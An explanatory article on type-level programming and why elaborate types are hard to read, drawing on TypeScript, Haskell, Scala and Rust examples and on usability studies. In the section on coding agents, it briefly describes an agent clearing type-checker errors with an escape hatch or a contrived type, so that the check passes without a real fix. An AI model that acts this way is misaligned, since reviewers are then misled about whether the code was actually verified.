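# Elaborate types in AI-generated code: when type-level programming becomes hard to read

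## Types, type checkers and programs written in types

A type describes the values that some part of a program may hold and what the program may do with them. For example, a price is a number, so code may multiply it. Most types in most programs are about that simple, but several languages, including TypeScript, Haskell, Scala and Rust, also let programmers put branches, loops and lookups into types. Writing types that compute other types in this way is called type-level programming. Such types can rule out mistakes that simpler ones let through, but they can also be harder to read than the code they describe. That matters more now that AI systems write code in these languages, because a person who approves the code has to read its types as well.

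### What a type checker does

A type checker is a program that tests, before code runs, whether the code uses values as their declared types allow. TypeScript, Microsoft's extension of the web language JavaScript, is largely a type checker. *The Basics*, a chapter of the official TypeScript handbook, gives an example in which one line stores the text "hello!" under the name `message` and the next line tries to call `message` as a function. JavaScript would fail when it reached the second line, but the checker reports beforehand that text is not callable. In a large program, the same kind of test finds a misspelt property name in code that nobody has run for months.

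After checking a program, the compiler erases the types and leaves ordinary JavaScript. TypeScript guarantees that code moved from JavaScript runs the same way as before, even where the checker has found type errors. Types therefore have no effect while a program runs. If a server sends a person's age as the word "forty", declaring the age as a number will not make the program reject it. Types are only for the checker, the programmer's editing tools and people reading the code.

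### One type, built up in steps

A record type lists the properties of a piece of data:

```ts
type Person = { name: string; age: number };
```

`string` means text. The checker accepts `{ name: "Ada", age: 36 }` as a `Person` but rejects `{ name: "Ada", age: "36" }`, because the quotation marks make the age text instead of a number. `Person` is a plain type, which means a reader can understand it directly from its definition.

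A generic is a type or function with type parameters, which are placeholders that the programmer fills in on use. Here `T` is the placeholder:

```ts
type Versioned<T> = { current: T; previous: T };

type PersonHistory = Versioned<Person>;
// result: { current: Person; previous: Person }
```

In *TypeScript Types as a Programming Language*, Michel suggests reading a generic as a function that takes one type and returns another. `Versioned` is a very simple example, since it only copies its input into two places.

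A mapped type does more. It applies a rule to every property of another type. The one below, adapted from TypeScript's *Mapped Types*, turns each property into a getter, a small method that returns the property's value:

```ts
type Getters<T> = {
  [K in keyof T as `get${Capitalize<string & K>}`]: () => T[K]
};

type PersonGetters = Getters<Person>;
// result: { getName: () => string; getAge: () => number }
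```

The expression `keyof T` gives the property names of the input, here "name" and "age", and `K in` steps through them. The part after `as` builds each new name by capitalising the first letter of the original and putting "get" in front. `string & K` is needed because JavaScript also allows property names that aren't text. On the right, `() => T[K]` describes a function that takes no arguments and returns a value of the original property's type.

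A programmer could have written out the two getters by hand in less space. The mapped type is useful when someone later adds an `email` property to `Person`. `PersonGetters` then gains `getEmail` automatically, and the checker reports an error wherever the code fails to supply it.

The last piece is the conditional type, which chooses between two types by testing whether one type fits another. According to the TypeScript 2.8 release notes, `T extends U ? X : Y` is `X` when `T` is assignable to `U`, and otherwise `Y`. Assignable means that a value of type `T` can be used wherever a `U` is required. If `T` still contains a placeholder, the checker may have to delay the choice until an actual type replaces the placeholder.

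Conditional types can also pull a type apart. In JavaScript a promise is a stand-in for a value that will arrive later, such as the answer from a server, and `Promise<Person>` is the type of a promise that will deliver a `Person`. This type gets at what is inside:

```ts
type Unwrap<T> = T extends Promise<infer Inner> ? Inner : T;

type A = Unwrap<Promise<Person>>;  // result: Person
type B = Unwrap<number>;           // result: number
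```

The keyword `infer` creates a new type variable and sets it to whatever type appears in that position. `Promise<Person>` matches the pattern, so `Inner` becomes `Person`. `number` doesn't match, so the result is still `number`. TypeScript's *Conditional Types* introduces `infer` with a similar example for arrays.

These pieces nest like function calls. `Getters<Unwrap<Promise<Person>>>` unwraps the promise, then builds the getters, producing the same `PersonGetters` as before. A reader who sees only that line has to work through both steps to know the result.

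### Recursion, and why the types form a full language

`Unwrap` removes a single layer. A promise can contain another promise, though, and for that the type has to call itself:

```ts
type DeepUnwrap<T> = T extends Promise<infer Inner> ? DeepUnwrap<Inner> : T;

type C = DeepUnwrap<Promise<Promise<Person>>>;
// step 1: DeepUnwrap<Promise<Person>>
// step 2: DeepUnwrap<Person>
// result: Person
```

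TypeScript 4.5 added a built-in type for this, `Awaited`. It also works on a union, which is a type made up of alternatives. Given "either a boolean or a promise of a number", it returns "either a boolean or a number", because the checker applies the conditional type to each alternative separately and combines the results.

Once types can branch and refer to themselves, they can calculate, even without built-in arithmetic. Zero can be a record marked as zero, and every other number can be a record that contains the number before it. To add three to four, a type removes one layer of record from the three and wraps one around the four, repeating this until the three reaches zero. Multiplication is repeated addition. In 2017, these methods were already enough to write a type in TypeScript 2.2 that tests whether a number is prime. The programmer Dimitri Mitropoulos has since run the video game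 Doom in the type system, a project that is the subject of the Syntax podcast interview *This guy is nuts (TypeScript Doom)* (2026).

A system is Turing complete if it can express any computation a computer can perform, given unlimited time and memory. TypeScript's types qualify because they have conditional branching and can keep growing to hold more data. Learning TypeScript's post *extreme explorations of typescripts type system* describes this second requirement as an arbitrarily large memory. The post also warns that complex logic in types becomes unreadable, so most applications keep it to a minimum.

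A Turing-complete type system can express every computation, including ones that never end, and no general method can tell in advance which ones those are. *Why does a Turing-complete type system make type checking undecidable?* (2017) discusses Radu Grigore's proof that Java's generics are Turing complete, as TypeScript's types are. Grigore at first concluded that all Java type checkers have bugs, but narrowed the claim in the published paper to say that a checker that provably never gives a wrong answer can't also be guaranteed to finish.

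### The depth limits

In practice the compiler stops evaluating a type when it reaches a limit. The 4.5 release notes give the example of a type that tries to unpack an endless series of nested boxes. The checker stops and reports that the type is "excessively deep and possibly infinite". The word "possibly" is needed because the limit also stops computations that would have finished. Before version 4.5, for example, a type that trimmed spaces from the front of a text failed when there were 50 of them.

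That version relaxed the limit for tail recursion, where a type's last step is to call itself. The checker can then drop each step before it starts the next, as it can with `DeepUnwrap`. A type that collects the letters of a word doesn't qualify if the checker must keep each letter while it processes the rest. The programmer can rewrite it with a helper type and an extra parameter that gathers the letters. The new version can process longer words before it reaches the limit, but it takes longer to read.

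Anhaia, in *How `tsc` Crashes With 14 Lines of Recursive Types*, puts the current limits at about 1,000 steps for tail recursion and between 50 and 100 for other kinds. He reports the same numbers for TypeScript 6 and for the rewritten compiler behind version 7. Anhaia is a blogger, but his account is consistent with Microsoft's *Announcing TypeScript 7.0* (2026), from 8 July, which describes a port of the compiler to Go that kept the structure and logic of the old code and typically runs full builds 8 to 12 times as fast. With the same limits, the faster checker reaches them sooner. The beta of version 7.1 followed on 20 October, according to Releasebot's *TypeScript Updates & Release Notes* (2026), with a new programming interface among its main additions.

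Anhaia's demonstration is less reliable than his numbers. His fourteen lines define a record that nests without end, not 60 levels deep as he says. The type that builds the record never counts down. At each level it makes a list of 60 items, measures the list, and passes 60 on to the next level. The example is therefore a more complicated version of the endless box. Anhaia misread his own code even though he is promoting a book on TypeScript's type system.

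His more useful observation is that people who never write recursive types can hit the limit anyway. A typical web project may use one library for server calls, another for database access and a third for input checks. Each library has its own recursive types, and combining them can make the checker exceed its limit on an ordinary line of code.

The compiler's limit on recursion depth does not always prevent a crash. GitHub's *Regression* (2026), a bug report from January, describes a recursive type for which TypeScript 5.7 and 5.8 reported the depth error but version 5.9.3 crashed. Upgrading the compiler can also change a type's result, even if nobody edits the type. When a type splits a string into characters, TypeScript 7.0 keeps an emoji whole, whereas earlier versions cut it into two meaningless halves. Microsoft calls this a breaking change for some types that compute the length of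 a string. *TypeScript Recursive Conditional Types*, a page of programming notes, advises using recursive types sparingly and leaving one out if it would fail on realistic inputs.

### Other routes: Haskell, Scala and Rust

Haskell has type families, which are functions from types to types that the programmer defines by equations. For example, one equation might state that the element type of a list of numbers is a number, and another that the element type of a text is a character. Haskell also has generalised algebraic data types (GADTs), in which each way of building a value can fix the type's parameters differently. The standard example is a list that carries its length in its type. The empty list has length zero, and putting an item in front of a list of length *n* gives length *n* + 1. A function that takes the first item can then require a length of at least one, and the checker rejects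 any program that might pass it an empty list. When a program joins two such lists, a type family adds the lengths. Eisenberg (2016), in *Dependent Types in Haskell*, judged that these features had brought the language "to the doorstep of dependent types", meaning types that depend on ordinary values, though the constructions were often painful. Haskell also has type classes, which are named sets of operations, such as testing for equality, for which the compiler finds the right implementation from the type at hand.

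Scala gets much of its power from implicits, which are arguments that the programmer leaves out and the compiler supplies by searching for something of the right type. For instance, to sort a list of pairs, a program needs an ordering for pairs. The compiler finds a rule that builds one from an ordering for each half, then searches for those two orderings. Rules that call other rules amount to recursion, and a long chain of them can do real computation that isn't visible in the line of code that triggered it. Scala 3 also has match types, which resemble TypeScript's conditional types and, like them, can recurse uncontrollably. Lightrun's *lampepfl dotty infinite loop during typing match types*, a copy of a 2021 bug report, describes a library that sent the Scala 3 compiler into an endless loop, leaving the user with no error message to start from.

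Rust, a language for fast, low-level software, has traits. A trait is a named set of operations that a type can implement, much like a Haskell type class, and an implementation may carry conditions. A test in the Rust compiler's own suite defines a trait called `Dot` that holds for the empty list, and for a longer list whenever it holds for the rest of that list. To establish that `Dot` holds for a list of three items, the compiler checks lists of two, one and zero items. The test also contains a function that calls itself with a list one item longer each time. When the program runs, a counter would stop the function after one extra call, but the compiler prepares a separate copy of the function for every list type that could occur. Because there are infinitely many such types, the compiler continues until it reaches a recursion limit. By then the type in the error message is so long that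 the compiler prints a shortened form and names a file that holds the rest.

### Escape hatches

All four languages let a programmer bypass the checker with escape hatches, which are constructs that switch off type checking at one spot. TypeScript has several. The type `any` permits every operation on a value. A type assertion states that a value has a given type, which the checker largely accepts without verifying. Suppression comments silence the errors on the next line. Even without escape hatches, the guarantee is incomplete because TypeScript is admittedly unsound in places, meaning that a value can have a different type from the declared one even though the checker found no error.

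Elaborate types and escape hatches often occur together, as they do in Michel's article. He writes a function that merges several named functions into one, whose first argument is the name of the function to run. Its intricate type helps callers catch mistakes. For example, anyone who asks for blog posts and filters them by a property that only authors have gets an error immediately. Inside the function, however, Michel uses a type assertion to declare that the code matches this type. The checker would therefore have accepted the function even if he had forgotten to pass the arguments along. Callers see only the precise type, so they can't tell that the checker hasn't confirmed that the code matches it.

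### Coding agents and the review of their work

A coding agent is an AI system that edits code, runs tools and revises its work in a loop. With TypeScript, the agent typically reads the task and the relevant files, writes a change, and runs `tsc`, the command that starts the checker. `tsc` returns a list of errors with line numbers. The agent edits the code and runs `tsc` again until the list is empty or it gives up. Microsoft's announcement of TypeScript 7.0 includes an AI agent among those who might run `tsc` and go through its output on an ordinary working day. Speed matters because the agent may repeat the loop many times. With version 7.0, a full build of the code for Sentry, an error-tracking service, fell from 139.8 seconds to 15.7.

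The work usually ends in a pull request, a set of code changes submitted for review before it is merged into the project. In April, for example, TypeScript's lead designer, Anders Hejlsberg, opened one from his GitHub account (ahejlsberg, 2026). It changed how the new checker recognises that a type is repeating itself, so that an assignment which used to pass now produces an error. Automated tests ran on it, and GitHub's AI assistant Copilot posted an overview. AI can write a change or help review it, but in many projects a person still has to read the change and decide whether to accept it.

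What that person finds depends on how the agent removed the errors. It may have corrected the code, written a more intricate type that the existing code happens to satisfy, or used an escape hatch. In each case `tsc` reports no errors, however hard the result is to read.

A reviewer who sees a plain type such as `Person` knows almost at once what data the code handles. An elaborate type is one that a reader can understand only by working through a computation like those above, or through many type parameters. It may rule out more mistakes, but the reviewer has to work through it before learning which ones. If agents write many such types, reviewers could end up unable to read the part of a program that was supposed to help them understand the rest.

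## What makes a type hard to read

An elaborate type is a readability problem only when someone has to know which values it accepts or why the checker rejected one. A programmer can call a library function for years without reading the type behind it. O'Reilly's TypeScript Cookbook warns that conditional types can lead programmers into "crafting types that are too hard to read".

### Long, unfamiliar and wrong types

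People also call a type unreadable because it is long, because they don't know the notation, or because it is wrong, but these problems are different from elaborateness. A record with sixty properties takes a while to read, but a reader can understand each line without the others and can search for `email` if that is all they need. Newcomers may not understand notation such as `keyof T` until someone explains it. Even an expert has to work through an elaborate type every time, because its meaning changes with its input.

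A type can be wrong and still be easy to read. If a programmer declares a person's age as text when the rest of the program treats it as a number, a reviewer can see the mistake in the definition. But a reviewer can't tell whether an elaborate type is right until they have worked out what it does. Length is a poor warning sign. `DeepUnwrap`, the recursive type that unwraps nested promises, fits on one line, so a line count would miss it, as would a complexity score that depends mostly on length.

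### Working out a type by hand

Many libraries for web forms let a programmer refer to a nested value by a dotted path, such as "user.address.city". A recursive type can list every valid path, so that the checker catches misspelt ones:

```ts
type Account = {
  id: number;
  user: {
    name: string;
    address: { city: string };
  };
};

type Paths<T extends object> = {
  [K in keyof T & string]: T[K] extends object
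    ? K | `${K}.${Paths<T[K]>}`
    : K
}[keyof T & string];

type AccountPaths = Paths<Account>;
```

The mapped type goes through the properties one at a time. If a property holds a simple value, the result is just its name. If it holds an object, the result is either its name or its name followed by a dot and any path inside that object (the vertical bar means "or"). This produces a record, but only its values are needed, so the brackets on the last line look up all its properties at once to get those values as a union.

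None of that reveals what `AccountPaths` is. To find out, a reader has to go down three levels and come back up:

```ts
// Paths<Account>
//   id is a number     -> "id"
//   user is an object  -> "user", and "user." before each path in:
//     Paths<type of user>
//       name is text          -> "name"
//       address is an object  -> "address", and "address." before each path in:
//         Paths<type of address>
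//           city is text      -> "city"
//       together: "name" | "address" | "address.city"
// result: "id" | "user" | "user.name" | "user.address" | "user.address.city"
```

By the time the reader reaches `city`, they have two unfinished answers to keep in mind. To finish them, they also need to know that when a template (an expression in backticks that builds text) contains a union, TypeScript builds one text for each member of the union. The TypeScript 4.1 release notes show a template ending in "fish" that turns two quantities and two colours into four phrases, from "one fish" to "blue fish".

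A handwritten union of the five paths would be easy to read. Like `Getters`, `Paths` keeps up with changes to its input, but its result can also change in ways that aren't apparent from its definition. If a programmer makes `user` optional by adding a question mark after its name in `Account`, the type of `user` under TypeScript's strict settings becomes "this object or undefined". That union as a whole doesn't count as an object, so the conditional type takes the other branch and the result shrinks to `"id" | "user"`, losing three of the five paths.

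### Rules that aren't in the text

The optional property causes trouble because of a rule about unions that a reader can't see in the code. TypeScript's handbook explains the rule with a type that turns its input into an array:

```ts
type ToArray<T> = T extends any ? T[] : never;

type A = ToArray<string | number>;
// step 1: ToArray<string> | ToArray<number>
// result: string[] | number[]
```

Someone reading this for the first time would probably expect an array that can hold both strings and numbers. The actual result is "an array of strings or an array of numbers", which excludes the mixed list `["a", 1]`. The checker has applied the conditional type to each member separately, as it does with `Awaited`. Square brackets on both sides of `extends` switch this off:

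```ts
type ToArrayTogether<T> = [T] extends [any] ? T[] : never;

type B = ToArrayTogether<string | number>;
// result: (string | number)[]
```

The rule applies only when the type under test is a bare type parameter. `[T]` is a tuple type containing the parameter, so the checker tests the union as a whole. `Paths` tests `T[K]`, which isn't a bare parameter either, so an optional `user` fails the test.

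The condition in `ToArray` is there only to make the checker split the union. Without it, `ToArray<string | number>` would accept mixed lists. But the condition looks pointless because every type fits `any`, so a programmer might shorten the definition to `T[]`, expecting no change.

The same rule can mislead a careful reader who substitutes the input by hand. In *why are generic types evaluated differently from concrete*, Price tried the handbook's `ToArray` on `string & number`. No value is both a string and a number, so the checker reduces that type to `never`, the type with no values, and `ToArray` returns `never`. When Price wrote out the same condition without a type parameter, the result was `never[]`, an array type. The results differ because the checker splits a union only when the condition has a type parameter. It treats `never` as a union with no members, so splitting it leaves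 nothing to apply the condition to.

Programmers usually assume that replacing a name with its definition won't change the result, a property called referential transparency. Price's puzzle follows from a documented rule, but a compiler bug can also break this property. *Conditional type eagerly calculated to be invariant breaks referential transparency* (2025), a report on TypeScript 5.9.3, is labelled "Bug" and "Cursed?" in the project's issue tracker. A reader may therefore work out a type correctly on paper and still get a different answer from the checker.

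### Parameters that pile up

A type can be hard to read even when it computes very little. He, Jia and Rompf (2026), in *Let Functions Speak*, show how type parameters accumulate when functions take other functions as arguments:

```ts
function logDecorator<A, B>(fn: (x: A) => B): (x: A) => B { ... }

function subscribe<A, B, C, D>(next: (x: A) => B, error: (e: C) => D) { ... }
```

A type becomes harder to read as it gains type parameters, because the reader has to remember which letter belongs to which function. `logDecorator` wraps a function to log each call. To accept any function, it needs one type parameter for the input and another for the output. `subscribe` takes one function for new data and another for errors, so it needs four. Each additional function can add two more, and code that only passes the functions along has to repeat the parameters.

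Two built-in TypeScript types avoid this. `Parameters<T>` extracts the arguments of a function type and `ReturnType<T>` extracts its result, so `logDecorator` needs only one type parameter, `T`, for the whole function. This makes the signature shorter and easier to read but less safe, because the wrapper's own code passes the checker only if `T` is declared as a function from `any` to `any`. He and colleagues demonstrate the risk with a wrapper that converts the result to capital letters. The checker accepts it, but the program crashes when the wrapped function returns a number.

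Definitions are also spread across files. In the example above, `Account` and `Paths` are next to each other, but in a real project `Account` might be in a file about customers, `Paths` in a library, and the function that uses `AccountPaths` somewhere else. A pull request that made `user` optional would show the reviewer one changed line in the customer file, but not the type that depends on it.

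### Definition, pop-up and error message

Programmers see a type in its definition, in the pop-up an editor shows when they point at a name, and in error messages. The same type can be easy to read in one of these places and hard in another. The definition of `Paths` takes several minutes to work through, but pointing at `AccountPaths` in an editor shows the five finished paths, because the checker has already computed them.

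Editor pop-ups don't always help. For a parameter called `options` of type `Options`, the editor used to show only `options: Options`, so the programmer had to open the definition to see the properties. According to the release notes for TypeScript 5.9, the editor also sometimes cut long pop-ups short and often left out the most important part. That version raised the default maximum length and previewed a button that expands type names. Inside a generic function, no pop-up can show the final result, because the type parameter doesn't have a value yet. A reviewer reading a pull request in a web browser usually has no pop-ups and sees only the text of the definitions.

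Error messages tend to show a result without the reasons for it. In *custom reusable form.Field component, trying to use Form Composition*, a user of a form library passed a field's name to a component and got the message "Type 'string' is not assignable to type 'never'". The message was accurate, since some computation had ended in `never` and no name would have been acceptable. But it didn't show which input had led to `never`, and the user asked whether they were doing something wrong.

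Library authors can reduce this problem. In a May 2025 Hacker News discussion, reproduced on the site frontpage, eyelidlessness suggested ending a conditional type in a string such as "Expected a Collection" instead of the usual `never`, so that the string appears in the error message. Another commenter, arjvik, pointed out that the checker would then accept that exact string as a valid value.

### "Hyper-typing" and TanStack Form

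*Hyper-Typing* (Scanferla, 2025), an essay by a software consultant, uses the term for libraries that pursue perfect type safety until their types are almost unusable. Scanferla thinks this happens gradually. One more constraint gives callers an error in a case the types used to accept, another gives them a better hint, and each seems worthwhile by itself. He says he often does this too.

Scanferla's example is TanStack Form, a library for building web forms. A programmer supplies the form's default values, and the library infers the type of every field from them, however deeply nested, which Scanferla calls impressive. But when he looked up the type of `meta`, a property of each field, he found `FieldMeta`, which has 17 type parameters. It combines two other types, which take the same 17 parameters and contain the actual properties. After reformatting the file and studying it for a couple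 of minutes, he began to understand it and found nothing too obscure. The type was hard to read because of its many parameters and the series of definitions he had to follow, more than because of any intricate computation.

Scanferla's main complaint is about what happens when users eventually have to write one of the library's types themselves, perhaps to pass a field to their own function. He says he often gives up at that point and uses `any`, "losing more type safety than I gained". This is plausible, because `any` turns off the simple checks along with the sophisticated ones. A library with very precise types can therefore leave its users with less protection than one with cruder types.

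Scanferla now prefers libraries with less accurate types, or tools that generate plain types from a description of the data, as the website framework Astro does. He relies on his own experience with a few libraries and did not measure how readers perform. Many commenters recognised the problem but disagreed about the cause. One of them, nine_k, saw the 17 parameters as a sign of too little abstraction, since the authors could have split the type into smaller ones with descriptive names. Another, chamomeal, thought that a form library has so many options that accurate types are bound to be complicated, and that users mostly need a few written examples of correct use. A third, koito17, objected that simpler types don't reduce the complexity of JavaScript and only move errors from type checking to runtime. He added that projects he had worked on forbid explicit use of `any`. That ban prevents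 the workaround Scanferla describes but doesn't make the type easier to write.

One commenter, Waterluvian, offered dotted paths as a counterexample and called them "very, very easy to reason about". He was describing how he uses them, with the editor suggesting valid paths as he types. The pop-up for `Paths` is easy to read, and most users never open the definition.

None of the commenters identified themselves as an author of TanStack Form, and its authors don't appear to have replied to the essay. Under the heading "Generics are grim", *Philosophy*, in TanStack's documentation, says that users should never need to fill in a type parameter or name an internal type, because the library infers everything from the default values. If that works, users can leave the 17 parameters to the type checker.

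It works less well when a user wants to split up a large form. In mid-2025 a user called eager-peach wanted to move part of an overgrown component into a separate function, which needed a declared type for the form. Luca, answering for the library's developers in *Sharing form type to custom hooks for cleaner code*, said that extracting the type with `ReturnType` should be fine. He said writing it out would be a mistake, because TypeScript requires a programmer to supply either all of the type parameters or none, and the form type had recently grown from 10 parameters to 12 and might grow again. The library offered ready-made types for such cases, but he called them "rather limited".

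TanStack has since rewritten the library. The documentation for version 2, *TypeScript*, still advises against writing the parameter lists by hand and points to helper types for passing forms and fields between components. It also warns that a minor update may reveal a type error in code that used to pass. TanStack's alpha announcement credits user feedback and promises "safer types". For instance, the checker can now reject a number input on a text field, which version 1 allowed. The announcement doesn't mention reducing the number of type parameters.

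### How common computed types are

Most computed types in popular projects are much simpler than `FieldMeta` or `Paths`. In March 2026, He and colleagues searched the 100 most-starred TypeScript repositories on GitHub for `ReturnType` and `Parameters`, the built-in types that extract a function's return type and parameter types. They found `ReturnType` in 88 repositories, `Parameters` in 82, and at least one of the two in 90. The search returned 1,782 code fragments with `ReturnType` and 1,155 with `Parameters`. The true totals are higher because GitHub returns at most 30 files per repository for each search.

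In 76% of the `ReturnType` fragments and 54% of the `Parameters` fragments, the programmer applied the type directly to a specific existing function. The most common case, with 224 fragments, involves `setTimeout`, JavaScript's timer function. It returns a number in web browsers but an object in Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. `ReturnType<typeof setTimeout>` means "whatever `setTimeout` returns in this environment". A reader hardly has to work out the resulting type, although the type checker does. Another 269 fragments also unwrap a promise, which adds one step.

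Some of these uses are workarounds. In the Hacker News discussion, a programmer called masto complained that some libraries don't export types he needs, so he has to recover them with `ReturnType` and `Parameters`. That is close to what eager-peach did.

The harder uses apply `ReturnType` and `Parameters` to a placeholder, as the one-parameter version of `logDecorator` does. He and colleagues found a bare name, which could be a placeholder or a named function type, in 136 `ReturnType` fragments (about 8%) and 176 `Parameters` fragments (about 15%). Many belong to reusable wrappers, such as functions that limit how often another function can run. Every such wrapper they inspected relied on `any`. They were arguing for a safer alternative they had designed, but the pattern is easy to confirm in the code they quote from projects such as Rocket.Chat.

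Their count covers two built-in types, so it can't show how many projects write recursive types like `Paths`. An older study, *TypeScript's Evolution* (Scarsbrook, Utting and Ko, 2023), gives slightly better evidence. It tracked 13 additions to TypeScript's syntax across 454 popular repositories between 2020 and 2022. Template types, which `Paths` uses to join names with dots, were the second most widely adopted, after a small change to how files import types. More than 20 repositories adopted renaming in mapped types, which `Getters` uses, within a year of its release. Fewer than 20 adopted constraints on `infer`, a refinement for extracting parts of types. The study recorded only whether a repository had ever used a feature, even in a test or an unfinished branch, so a single trivial use counted as much as a hundred intricate ones. Its data end in December 2022, before coding agents were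 in common use, so they mostly reflect what people chose to write themselves.

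## How well programmers cope with elaborate types

Researchers have barely measured how people cope with elaborate types. Ferdowsi (2023), in *The Usability of Advanced Type Systems*, found that until recently the inventors of such systems mostly tested them by writing programs themselves. Such tests can show that an expert can use the types, but not whether anyone else can. Most of the newer research concerns Rust's ownership rules, which determine what part of a program may change or free a piece of memory. Few studies involve types that compute, and those look at people writing or repairing code. The most informative one is about error messages in Rust.

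### A missing table, reported as a counter

Diesel is a Rust library for database queries that uses traits to check, before a program runs, that each query makes sense. The query below is adapted from an example that Gray, Crichton and Krishnamurthi (2025), in *An Interactive Debugger for Rust Trait Errors*, use to show how this can go wrong:

```rust
users::table
    // .inner_join(posts::table)
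    .filter(users::id.eq(posts::id))
    .select((users::id, users::name))
    .load::<(i32, String)>(conn)
```

The query looks for users whose ID matches that of a post. It has to join the table of posts to the table of users, but the two slashes comment out the line that does this. The compiler rejects the program, as Diesel's types are meant to ensure. However, it underlines `load`, on the last line, and reports that it expected the type `Once` but found `Never`.

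The message is accurate. Diesel's types count how often each table appears in a query, and `posts` should appear once but never does. The programmer didn't write `Once`, `Never` or anything about counting, though. The compiler got there through a chain of requirements:

```text
load requires a query that can run
  the query requires a valid filter
    the filter requires that its comparison uses only available columns
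      posts::id is available only if the query includes the posts table
        so the count for posts must be Once, but it is Never
```

The error message starts at the bottom of this chain and works upwards. It leaves out two steps, with a note that they are redundant, and shortens both `users::table` and `posts::table` to `table`, so two different types look the same. Gray and colleagues think one of the missing steps would have pointed to the faulty comparison. They slightly overstate the loss, because the next line of the message contains the same comparison inside a wrapper. Another note shows that `posts::columns::id` was required to implement `AppearsOnTable<users::table>` but doesn't, which nearly identifies the problem. A patient reader could find these clues among the long lines of Diesel's internal type names and work out the mistake. Printing every step in full could take more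 than 100 lines.

With Bevy, a library for writing games, the compiler's error message can omit the cause of the error. Suppose a function that updates the game has a parameter of type `Timer`, but Bevy requires the wrapped type `ResMut<Timer>`. Bevy can accept a function in two ways, so the compiler's search branches. The compiler reports the failure only up to that branch, so the message identifies the function as invalid without identifying the parameter as the cause.

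### The Argus experiment

Gray and colleagues built Argus, an extension for the VS Code editor that displays the compiler's entire search as a tree. It lists the deepest failures first, starting with those that look easiest to fix, and the programmer can unfold the steps that led to each one. In 17 hard-to-debug programs from a collection commissioned by the Rust Foundation, the median tree had 2,554 nodes and the largest had 36,794.

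In autumn 2024 the researchers tested Argus on 25 programmers with a median of three years' experience in Rust. Each of the seven tasks was a small program that failed to compile because of trait errors. Some tasks used Diesel, Bevy or the web library Axum. Others used two libraries invented for the study, one for potion recipes and one for space flights, so nobody could already know them. Each participant got four tasks at random, two with Argus and two without, and had ten minutes for each. Participants could use any resource, including web searches and AI assistants.

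| | Without Argus | With Argus |
|---|---|---|
| Located the fault | 38% | 84% |
| Median time to locate it | 9 min 58 s | 3 min 3 s |
| Fixed the fault | 32% | 50% |
| Median time to fix it | 10 min (the limit) | 8 min 7 s |

Each column covers 50 attempts, so participants located the fault 19 times without Argus and 42 times with it. That difference is too large to attribute to chance, even with so few people. The median of 9 minutes 58 seconds mostly reflects the time limit, since more than half of the attempts without Argus failed.

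The evidence on fixing faults is weaker. The difference was not quite statistically significant in a simple test (p = 0.07), but it was significant when the analysis allowed for differences between participants (p = 0.03). In at least 17 attempts with Argus, the participant found the fault but couldn't fix it in time. Someone who learns that Bevy doesn't accept `Timer` as a parameter still has to choose among about 30 kinds that it does accept.

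Very few participants read a whole error message, and in VS Code most of the text doesn't fit in the pop-up. But reading everything wouldn't always have helped. In tasks where the search branched, as in the Bevy example, participants without Argus found the relevant trait in only 29% of cases. Some participants with Argus, however, felt overwhelmed by the tree and spent their time on failures unrelated to the fault.

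Gray and colleagues chose mistakes already known to confuse beginners, and made the tasks similar to the examples that had led them to build Argus, so the 38% is not a success rate for trait errors in general. AI assistants have also improved a great deal since 2024, so programmers today would probably fix more of these errors, whether or not they understood them.

Everyone in the study worked with elaborate types, so the results show that a better display of the compiler's search helps people find faults, but not whether plain types would have helped more. A simpler version of Diesel might have accepted the faulty query and left the database to reject it when the program ran. Nobody has measured whether programmers would find that error faster.

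Similar tools for ordinary type errors have helped much less. *ChameleonIDE* (2023) compared an interactive tool with the standard messages of Haskell's main compiler, on errors from simple mismatches to missing type class instances. Gray and colleagues describe the tool's effects as extremely small. *Getting into the Flow* (2024) tested longer OCaml error messages that trace how conflicting types reached the place where they clash. The study did not show that these messages improved understanding, and many participants found them too long, especially for small programs.

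One possible explanation is that a tool can reveal little about an ordinary type error, whereas the Diesel error results from a long search that the programmer can't see. That would fit the idea that computed types cause their own kind of difficulty. But the studies used different languages, tools and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Whether readers look at types

A reviewer usually reads code that already compiles, so there is no error message to start from. The closest evidence comes from *Do Developers Read Type Information?* (Flint, Dyer and Sharif, 2026), a TypeScript experiment that used an eye tracker to record where people looked. Of the 26 participants, mostly undergraduates, 22 produced usable data, and ten of those rated themselves inexperienced or very inexperienced in TypeScript.

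Each participant read eight files. They had to summarise what four of them did and find a bug in each of the other four. The researchers prepared two versions of every file, one with type annotations (such as the `: number` in `age: number`) wherever the language allows them, and one with none. Participants saw some files with annotations and others without.

Participants did not look at or return to the lines containing declarations or annotations more often when annotations were present. How much they looked at these lines depended mainly on which file they were reading. Annotations made little difference to their answers either. Participants summarised the code correctly in 28 of 44 attempts both with and without annotations, and picked the line that needed fixing in 9 of 44 attempts with annotations and 12 of 44 without.

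The bug-finding scores were so low that any benefit from types would have been hard to detect. The code in the longest file (594 lines) did not allow for two settings that might be missing. Types can record that a setting is optional, so they might have helped with this bug. None of the 22 participants picked the right line, and only three of the 17 who had the annotated version described the cause correctly.

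Most participants nevertheless said that annotations help them understand code. They may be right, because the eye tracker could have missed quick glances or anything seen out of the corner of an eye. The researchers also recorded gaze by whole line, so in `let total: number = price * quantity`, looking at the calculation counted the same as looking at the type.

The study's main limitation here is that it included no elaborate types. The files were mostly short, with ordinary annotations. If reviewers pay as little attention to elaborate types as they did to these annotations, they will spend hardly any time on them but miss their mistakes. They might equally stop at an elaborate type because it looks strange, and spend several minutes on it. The experiment doesn't show which is more likely.

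### Generics and dependent types

Java still accepts the raw types it had before generics, which allows a direct comparison between simpler and more precise types. A raw `List` can hold anything, while a `List<String>` can hold only text. In a 2013 experiment that compared the two, generic types helped programmers use an undocumented library, made no difference to how long it took to fix type errors, and made a hierarchy of types harder to extend. Even simple generics therefore seem to have both benefits and drawbacks, but the result can't be generalized to types as elaborate as TanStack Form's `FieldMeta`, which has 17 type parameters.

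Languages with dependent types are at the other extreme. Their types can express almost any property of a value. In *Programs and Proofs in Practice*, Backx, Juhošová and colleagues (2026) watched and interviewed twelve users of three such languages, Agda, Rocq and Lean. They gave the Agda users a task they expected to be fairly simple, which was to decide whether a valid, partly solved Sudoku is still valid after a new number is added.

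Most of the experts over-engineered the Sudoku task. Some began with a type that only a valid Sudoku could satisfy, so every grid had to come with proof that no row, column or box contained a duplicate. They planned to add a new number and then test the result, but the type made it impossible to build a grid that broke the rules. Most participants ended up with a plain grid and a separate function that checks it for duplicates.

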